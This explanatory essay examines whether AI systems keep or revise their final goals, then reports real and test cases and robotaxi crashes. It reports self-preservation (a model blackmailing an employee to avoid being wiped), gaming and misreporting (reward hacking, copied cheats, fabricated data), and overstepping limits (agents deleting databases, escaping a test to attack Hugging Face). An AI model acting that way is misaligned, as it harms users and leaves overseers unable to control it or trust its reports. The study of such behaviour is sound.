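The finality argument does not cover what a machine's final goal will be. Bostrom argues in his *orthogonality thesis* that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A *superintelligence*, a machine far more capable than people at almost everything, might have the sole final goal of calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on an island.

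In Bostrom's best-known example, people give a machine the final goal of making paper clips, and it improves itself until it is superintelligent. It becomes much better at making paper clips but never doubts that they are worth making. It eventually turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people. *Instrumental Convergence?* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The machine is not hostile, but it foresees that people will die and accepts this because its goal gives their deaths no weight.

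Together, orthogonality and finality imply that a very intelligent machine could have any goal and would not outgrow it. That is a reason to fear a machine with a bad goal. It is also a reason for hope, because a superintelligence with the final goal of serving humanity would do so indefinitely and would guard against anything that might weaken its commitment. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky stress that nobody knows how to state such a goal precisely. If engineers got it slightly wrong, the machine would have a reason to stop them from correcting it.

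Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An intelligent machine with the goal of being stupid, for example, would not stay intelligent for long. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal. One of his arguments involves an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about the world. If someone connected it to a simpler machine with the goal of making paper clips, the simpler machine could query the oracle about the result of each option and pick the one that yields the most paper clips. Together, the two would be a superintelligent paper clip maker. Anyone who rejects this narrower claim has to explain why nobody could build such an oracle or use it this way.

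Dung finds some support in how engineers train machines today. In reinforcement learning, a system can become very good at increasing almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by circling endlessly instead of playing the game. He leaves open whether training on just any reward could also produce a superintelligence's wide range of abilities.

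However, none of this shows that dangerous goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, criticizes people for sliding from the claim that hostile AI is possible to a claim about how probable it is. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. The thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine is not bound to be good, but how likely a bad goal is depends on how people build and train the machine.

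### Could a superintelligence overlook ethics?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for fearing AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that escaped human control would need *general* intelligence, the broad kind that people have. But orthogonality is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may realize that the point is for both to enjoy themselves and let the child win, which an ordinary chess program cannot do.

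Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine suppose that, like Omohundro's chess robot, it could realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, yet would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If the machine can think broadly enough to consider being turned off, they see no reason why it could not also ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

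Häggström replies that the machine could ask the question, but would answer it by its own standard. To a machine that cares only about Go, "matters more" means "leads to more wins", so nothing matters more than winning. People could define moral terms independently of the machine's goals, for instance by the amount of suffering in the world. The machine might then agree that killing everyone would be bad in that sense, and do it anyway, because it does not care about suffering. Dung likewise says that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to follow them.

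Häggström argues that moral insight would change the machine's goal only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls these conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of them. Specialists are divided on parts of it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of philosophers who study the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that making a moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it.

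Even the Tall Order might not protect people. If morality truly required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace people with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom has discussed this possibility and suggested setting aside our galaxy for people and using the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure.

Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is one of the points in dispute. Müller and Cannon find no sound argument that superintelligence threatens human existence, but they accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

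### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig rejects the assumption, behind both the finality argument and the orthogonality thesis, that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world. His argument concerns a *general AI*, a machine that understands the world, including its own nature and history, as broadly as people do.

1. An agent understands its goal in terms of its understanding of the world.
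2. A general AI's understanding of the world will change as it learns, in ways that people cannot predict.
3. So its understanding of what its goal means may change too.
4. A general AI would also know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it.
5. So it would pursue a goal only if the goal seemed valid in light of the values it recognized.
6. Therefore, a general AI may reinterpret or replace the goal that people gave it.

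Totschnig illustrates how meaning can change with a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether an object shaped like a paper clip is still a paper clip if the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who could clip it. If the machine decides that it is not, it will stop well before it has converted the universe into paper clips.

Engineers might try to avoid the question by specifying the objects' exact shape, size and alloy. Totschnig thinks this would not work, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to the distance light travels in a vacuum. If the machine found those theories confused, it would be in the position of a modern engineer given instructions that mention phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. The engineer could conclude that the instructions are meaningless,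 or try to work out what their author would have written if he had known modern chemistry.

Totschnig expects a general AI to question the validity of its goal by asking what the goal is good for, as a person might. Philosophers have located the source of values in the objective world, in reason, in evolution and in the individual will. He argues that each of these views gives reason to expect a general AI to revise its original goal. He concludes that both the fear of a paper clip AI and the hope of keeping a superhuman AI under human control are unfounded.

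### Does reinterpreting a goal change it?

Bostrom distinguishes between changing one's goals and changing one's beliefs about them. Suppose a courier has to deliver a letter to the mayor and learns on the way that the town has just elected a new one. She now has to go to a different house to achieve the same goal. As an example of changing the goals themselves, Bostrom describes someone who does not particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

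The engineer with the phlogiston instructions falls somewhere in between. The instructions no longer refer to anything, so she has to make a choice of her own. If she tries to work out what their author would have wanted, she is still serving his purpose, but if she picks the reading she likes best, she has started to set her own purpose. Totschnig counts reinterpretation as self-government "for all practical purposes", although only the second response is clearly self-government.

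The distinction may matter little to the people affected, since either response could have unexpected results. A new interpretation also might not be kinder to them. For example, a machine that decided paper clips must have users might keep a few people alive to clip paper in an office.

The argument about validity has a different weakness, in the step from premise 4 to premise 5. A machine could know that nothing justifies its goal and still have no motive to drop it, just as Häggström's Go player could know that killing causes suffering and still have no motive to avoid it. People often disregard a goal that no value supports, but Totschnig assumes that any general intelligence would, which is the very point that defenders of finality dispute.

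He also goes too far in calling the fear of a paper clip AI unfounded, because dangerous values can't be ruled out if nobody can predict which values a general AI will adopt. Häggström pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If orthogonality holds, the path could end almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order holds, it ends at the true morality. Or there might be a limited number of possible end points, in which case designers would need to start the machine close to a good one.

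A commentary on Totschnig's paper from the perspective of computer science gives a more mundane reason why machines might change their goals. A machine can avoid changing its goal only if it can foresee which actions would change it. No machine can foresee this perfectly, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world itself. Practical machines also differ from the pure maximizer in the finality argument. Some have so little time that they settle for a good action instead of searching for the best one, and some pursue a goal they can complete, such as making enough paper clips.

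The commentary also questions whether a fixed final goal rules out full autonomy. A machine with the permanent goal of serving humanity might make paper clips until there are enough and then move on to something more useful. Many people would call it fully autonomous. It would not be fully self-governing, since it could never question that goal, but it would have much more freedom than a machine whose final goal is to make paper clips.

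Totschnig expects a general AI to find its own values, whereas the commentary suggests that people might supply them. Researchers have designed a component that blocks a weapon's choice of target if the attack would break the laws of war. If engineers could specify human values accurately and make them permanent, a machine might choose its own goals within those limits and remain friendly. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and existing components mostly restrict how a machine pursues its goal rather than giving it new goals.

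### Machines that cannot question their goals

A robotaxi operates independently but does not govern itself, so Hooker and Kim's argument gives no assurance that it will treat people ethically. They say that vehicles that are autonomous only as California law defines the term can threaten people. For such machines, they apply their principles to the designer.

They give the example of a nursing-home robot that offers patients their medicine and tells the nurses if someone refuses it. A patient may want to keep her refusal secret, but this is a wish and not a plan, so the robot does not violate her autonomy by reporting it. But if the medicine prevents disorientation and the nurses keep disoriented patients indoors, the report would interfere with any coherent plan she has to go out despite the risk. The designer can solve the problem by having the robot report refusals only for patients who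 agreed to this policy when they moved in. The robot would then respect its patients' autonomy, although the designer would have done all of the ethical reasoning.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) add that teaching a machine what people prefer is different from teaching it ethics. For instance, a robotaxi that learned from human drivers might pass cyclists too closely, because many drivers do.

The finality argument applies to a robotaxi in a simpler form. The car keeps its objective because it cannot change it, not because it has a reason to protect it. It will pursue a bad objective as steadily as a good one until the company changes it. A robotaxi that endangers cyclists is therefore a problem for its company to fix, regardless of which side is right about superintelligence.

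Totschnig agrees that a self-driving car's goal is fixed. The car learns only about road traffic, so it cannot come to a new understanding of what "safely and efficiently" means or why it matters.

AI agents are harder to classify. They have broad knowledge and have to interpret instructions given in ordinary language. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the files her company no longer needs. If the agent takes this to mean every file that nobody has opened for a year, it may delete the company's tax records. It has understood her goal differently than she did, without rejecting it or choosing one of its own. If it works unsupervised, she may not find out until the files are gone.

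## Have AI agents acted against the people they work for?

AI agents have deleted their users' data, cheated on tasks despite instructions not to, and, in a simulated company, blackmailed an employee. Some apparently misunderstood what they were doing, while others described the harm in their written reasoning and went ahead.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave language models from several developers jobs in a fictional company whose plans conflicted with the models' goals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests and how Anthropic later tried to correct the behaviour they revealed.

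In one version, the agent can read and send company email, and its goal is to serve American interests. The emails show that the company has new priorities and is about to wipe the agent, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. In a typical piece of reasoning, a model wrote that it could not serve American interests once it was gone. It wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but concluded that the stakes justified it.

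Two related tests gave the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across all three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

In the story, the agent foresees the harm to Kyle and accepts it. It can describe what it is doing to him, and it does it because that better serves its goal. Hurting him is not the goal, since the agent would have no reason to threaten him if the company cancelled the wipe. Omohundro's chess robot reasons the same way when it stops people from unplugging it so that it can win more games.

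### Were the tests contrived?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, argue that tests like this reveal little about how often models would misbehave in real use. They point out that the blackmail study itself describes its scenario as closing off other ways of achieving the goal and putting the model under strong pressure.

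"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which became famous as evidence that she could compose phrases. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed hours of recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. A test scenario in which only blackmail works might similarly prompt a model to blackmail.

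Anecdotes about AI can mislead too. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

They also criticize researchers for describing models as "willing" to do harm or as "pretending" to be good. A language model can play many characters, just as an actor can play a gangster without being one. To test whether a model's behavior reflects a motive or only the story it was given, they suggest harmless versions of the same conflict. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, its behavior in the shutdown test is poor evidence that it wants to survive.

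A member of Anthropic's alignment team partly conceded the point about realism, saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A demonstration built for that purpose can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how likely blackmail is.

The comparison with actors is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent playing a ruthless AI can send a real threat if it has a real email account.

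Kutasov and colleagues favour an explanation close to the critics'. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They still consider this a real defect, and they trace it to the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. The model had therefore not learned how to behave as an agent.

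### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests and in which the AI always resisted temptation. This only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

A less similar set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked even better. The AI in these examples has nothing to gain and no action to take. The rate fell to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text as the direct approach needed for the same result. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

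In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about that statement and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

A low score on one test can be misleading, however. After training on imitations of the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the broader methods. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee that it is safe elsewhere. They also do not expect the broader methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

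### Pleasing the grader

Developers often train agents with an automated grader that scores their work. An agent is *reward hacking* when it gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, as the tomato-watering agent did with a bucket over its head. An agent might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that.

A model that aims to please its grader is hard to detect, because when the grader rewards honesty, it behaves just like a model that aims to be honest. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about their graders. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

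The researchers trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
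|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The leaders always want the opposite of what the grader wants, so a model that followed its leaders would have a negative difference. Both versions followed the grader instead, the later one much more strongly. This choice was often explicit in the later version's written reasoning.

The same tendency appeared in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and leaders, while the balance between users and leaders changed comparatively little. Training a model to cheat also strengthened the tendency. An open OpenAI model's behaviour shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while that of a copy that had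 learned to reward hack shifted by 86.

The o3 versions never went through safety training, so these figures do not describe the model people used. But Højmark and colleagues collect signs of the same tendency in newer models. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was taking grading into account in around 5% of sampled episodes, even though neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

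Trying to please the grader leads to harm from a wrong objective, because a score is only a proxy for what people want. If the model recognizes that it is breaking a promise and does so anyway, the harm is also foreseen and accepted. Trying to please the grader also makes safety tests less informative. A model may behave well in a test because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, and this is little guide to what it will do when it expects no grader.

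### Cheating that spreads

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's cheating can influence others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail.

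When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork, before they could see their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when given this sentence, while 4 of 68 cheated in teams when Vaid removed it.

Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. Each team shared a record of its members' code, labeled to show whether it had passed. After the record showed a cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

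Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred agents from copying it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one.

Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and some agents did write that the team's records made the approach seem acceptable. A teammate's cheat also showed the others how to pass a faulty test that honest code always failed, which may be why many copied even rejected cheats.

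The cheating partly carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. No agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

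Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, which makes it hard to say how often cheating would start and spread in an ordinary workplace.

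This is another case of harm from a wrong objective. The employer wants working code, but the agents get credit for passing tests. Many agents gave more weight to evidence that the cheat would be accepted than to the employer's written rule against it.

These experiments avoid some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues found in earlier work. They compare agents that differ in one respect, such as a label or a belief about the grader, and they do not rely on a story about adultery or an AI facing shutdown.

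### Deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It did so during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, adds that the agent invented data to cover up its error.

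In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes this to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

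Both deletions look like harm by failure, since losing the data didn't help the agents complete their tasks. The invented data in the Replit case is harder to classify. It could have been a cover-up, which implies a motive, but the agent might also have filled the empty database with plausible records while trying to get the broken application running again.

An agent's own account of its mistake doesn't establish whether it acted against its user, because a language model can produce a fitting apology whatever caused the error. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then blamed its "own carelessness".

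The PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds, so its owner had no realistic chance to step in. Wiener warned about this situation, in which a machine acts too fast for anyone to stop it. An agent that needed approval before deleting anything could have misread the same task without doing damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In a more serious incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. An independent investigation by METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

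Experts disagree about whether to call this "going rogue". The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the term: "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), adding that it did so by cheating. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to more than two months before the attack and concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

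Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" for a different reason. They fear that investigators who focus on the agents' behaviour will overlook the decisions of OpenAI's managers and so help the company defend itself. Johnson and Verdicchio raised a similar concern when they asked who put the knife in the robot's hand.

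These views are largely compatible. The agents pursued a goal OpenAI gave them, in a way OpenAI did not want, in an environment OpenAI had built and failed to secure. They presumably broke in to succeed on the benchmark, not to cause harm for its own sake. The main victim was a company they did not work for.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from leading companies went against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or fabricated results. The count does not show how often such incidents happen, because it leaves out the tasks that agents completed without trouble.

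Newer models may behave better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. It was also less likely to lose data or make unauthorized transactions in realistic workplace tests. Some models have resisted shutdown or evaded oversight in tests, often when researchers gave them conflicting goals or told them to try.

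### Whose goals were they?

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that an agent examined its goal, judged it inadequate and chose another. People supplied the goal, whether it was serving American interests, fixing the code or passing the benchmark, and the agents came up with the blackmail, the cheating and the break-in as ways to achieve it.

According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the main alignment concern in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview was that the model sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to achieve a goal its user had given it.

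The o3 versions that followed their graders differ in that nobody gave them the goal of pleasing a grader. They acquired the tendency in training, much as the agent learning to open chests came to collect keys. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek approval for its own sake, or only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Their method cannot distinguish these possibilities, since either kind of model would do what the grader rewards as long as the grader had power over it.

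A hidden goal would make a model more dangerous, because the model could stop behaving well once it was no longer supervised. It still would not be self-governing unless it could also question that goal. An agent can therefore work against its employer in pursuit of a goal that neither of them chose.

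## What do crashes involving self-driving cars show?

Self-driving cars have injured and killed people, but in the best-documented crashes the cars had no goals beyond those their engineers gave them. These crashes happened because the software failed to recognize objects or followed rules that suited most situations but not the one at hand, and because companies supervised their cars poorly. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, has now driven enough miles to establish how often its cars injure people, but not how often they kill people.

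### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, was driving itself at about 44 mph. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's records. According to its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

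| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
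| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman crossing the road, it discarded its record of where she had been. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. So although it measured her position for several seconds as she walked steadily across the road, it never combined those measurements into a path. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

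With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified an imminent collision but did not brake hard. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or applying the brakes very abruptly. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert her when that second began. If the car could still avoid a crash afterwards, it would brake up to the limit. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently; it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

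The car hit the woman at 39 mph. When the one-second pause began, it was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph, too close to stop. If it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph, or somewhat faster because brakes take time to build up force. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive an impact at that speed than at 39 mph.

Uber said it introduced the pause because it was worried about false alarms. The same trade-off determines the braking threshold of the hypothetical Cars A and B. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. In these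 simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was then the only remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

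The NTSB also listed failures by Uber that contributed to the crash. The company had originally put two people in each test car, but switched to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division and rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing its operators. The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

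The crash was mainly harm by failure, because the software misclassified the woman and mispredicted her path. The last second is harder to classify, because the software predicted a collision and the car carried on, which resembles harm foreseen and accepted. But the software made no trade-off between that harm and anything else, since a fixed rule prevented hard braking whatever was in the road. Uber's engineers had made the trade-off earlier, when they decided how to handle false alarms and relied on the operator to cover the risk.

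After the crash, Uber removed the pause, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and brought back the second operator. It also changed the software to store an object's earlier positions and to account for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

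### The pedestrian dragged in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not detected that she was under the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after many kinds of collision, which is reasonable after a minor one. So this harm also resulted from a failure, and a rule that was safe only if the car had correctly identified what it hit made it worse. A human driver who felt that impact would probably have got out to look.

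Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its managers had also left the dragging out of the company's first report to the federal regulator. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had withheld information. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine.

### Waymo's recalls

In November 2026 Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, filed two recalls on the same day. Each appeared to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

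Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. In another incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. The company had corrected the problem with police signals before it filed the recall but was still working on the one with closed lanes.

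Waymo had already tried to fix a similar fault. In June it recalled 3,871 cars because the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving, according to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) lists 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026), but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

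According to American Bazaar, the regulator said the software may have missed the closure signs in some of the spring incidents, which would be a failure of perception. In others, it said, the software may have prioritized avoiding a different hazard. This is closer to a wrong objective, because the car may detect both dangers and still give too little weight to the workers behind the cones.

An earlier recall may have had a similar cause. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA in December, Waymo stated that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. Waymo also mentioned features designed to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles. If those features prompted the cars to move, a rule meant to help priority vehicles put other road users at risk.

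In these cases, people decided how the software should handle uncertainty, which roads it should drive on and whether a fix was good enough. None of the cars tried to harm anyone or faced the choice between two victims that philosophers often discuss.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

Crash rates are needed to judge whether self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of people in the United States every year, because a few bad cases cannot settle the question. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated web page, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares crashes on surface streets with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

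| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, with the figures for human drivers treated as exact. They therefore account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the comparison.

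Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because busy city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. For the "any reported injury" category, they raise the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. They don't make this adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

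The benchmark counts the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts every crash involving one of its cars, so comparing its rate with one crash per 200 miles would make its cars look twice as dangerous as equally safe human drivers.

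The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, for human drivers as well as for Waymo. On 16 November 2026, for example, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that had stopped at a junction in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. Three people went to hospital, including the driver of the SUV, who was in critical condition. A crash like this counts against Waymo even if its cars could not have prevented it.

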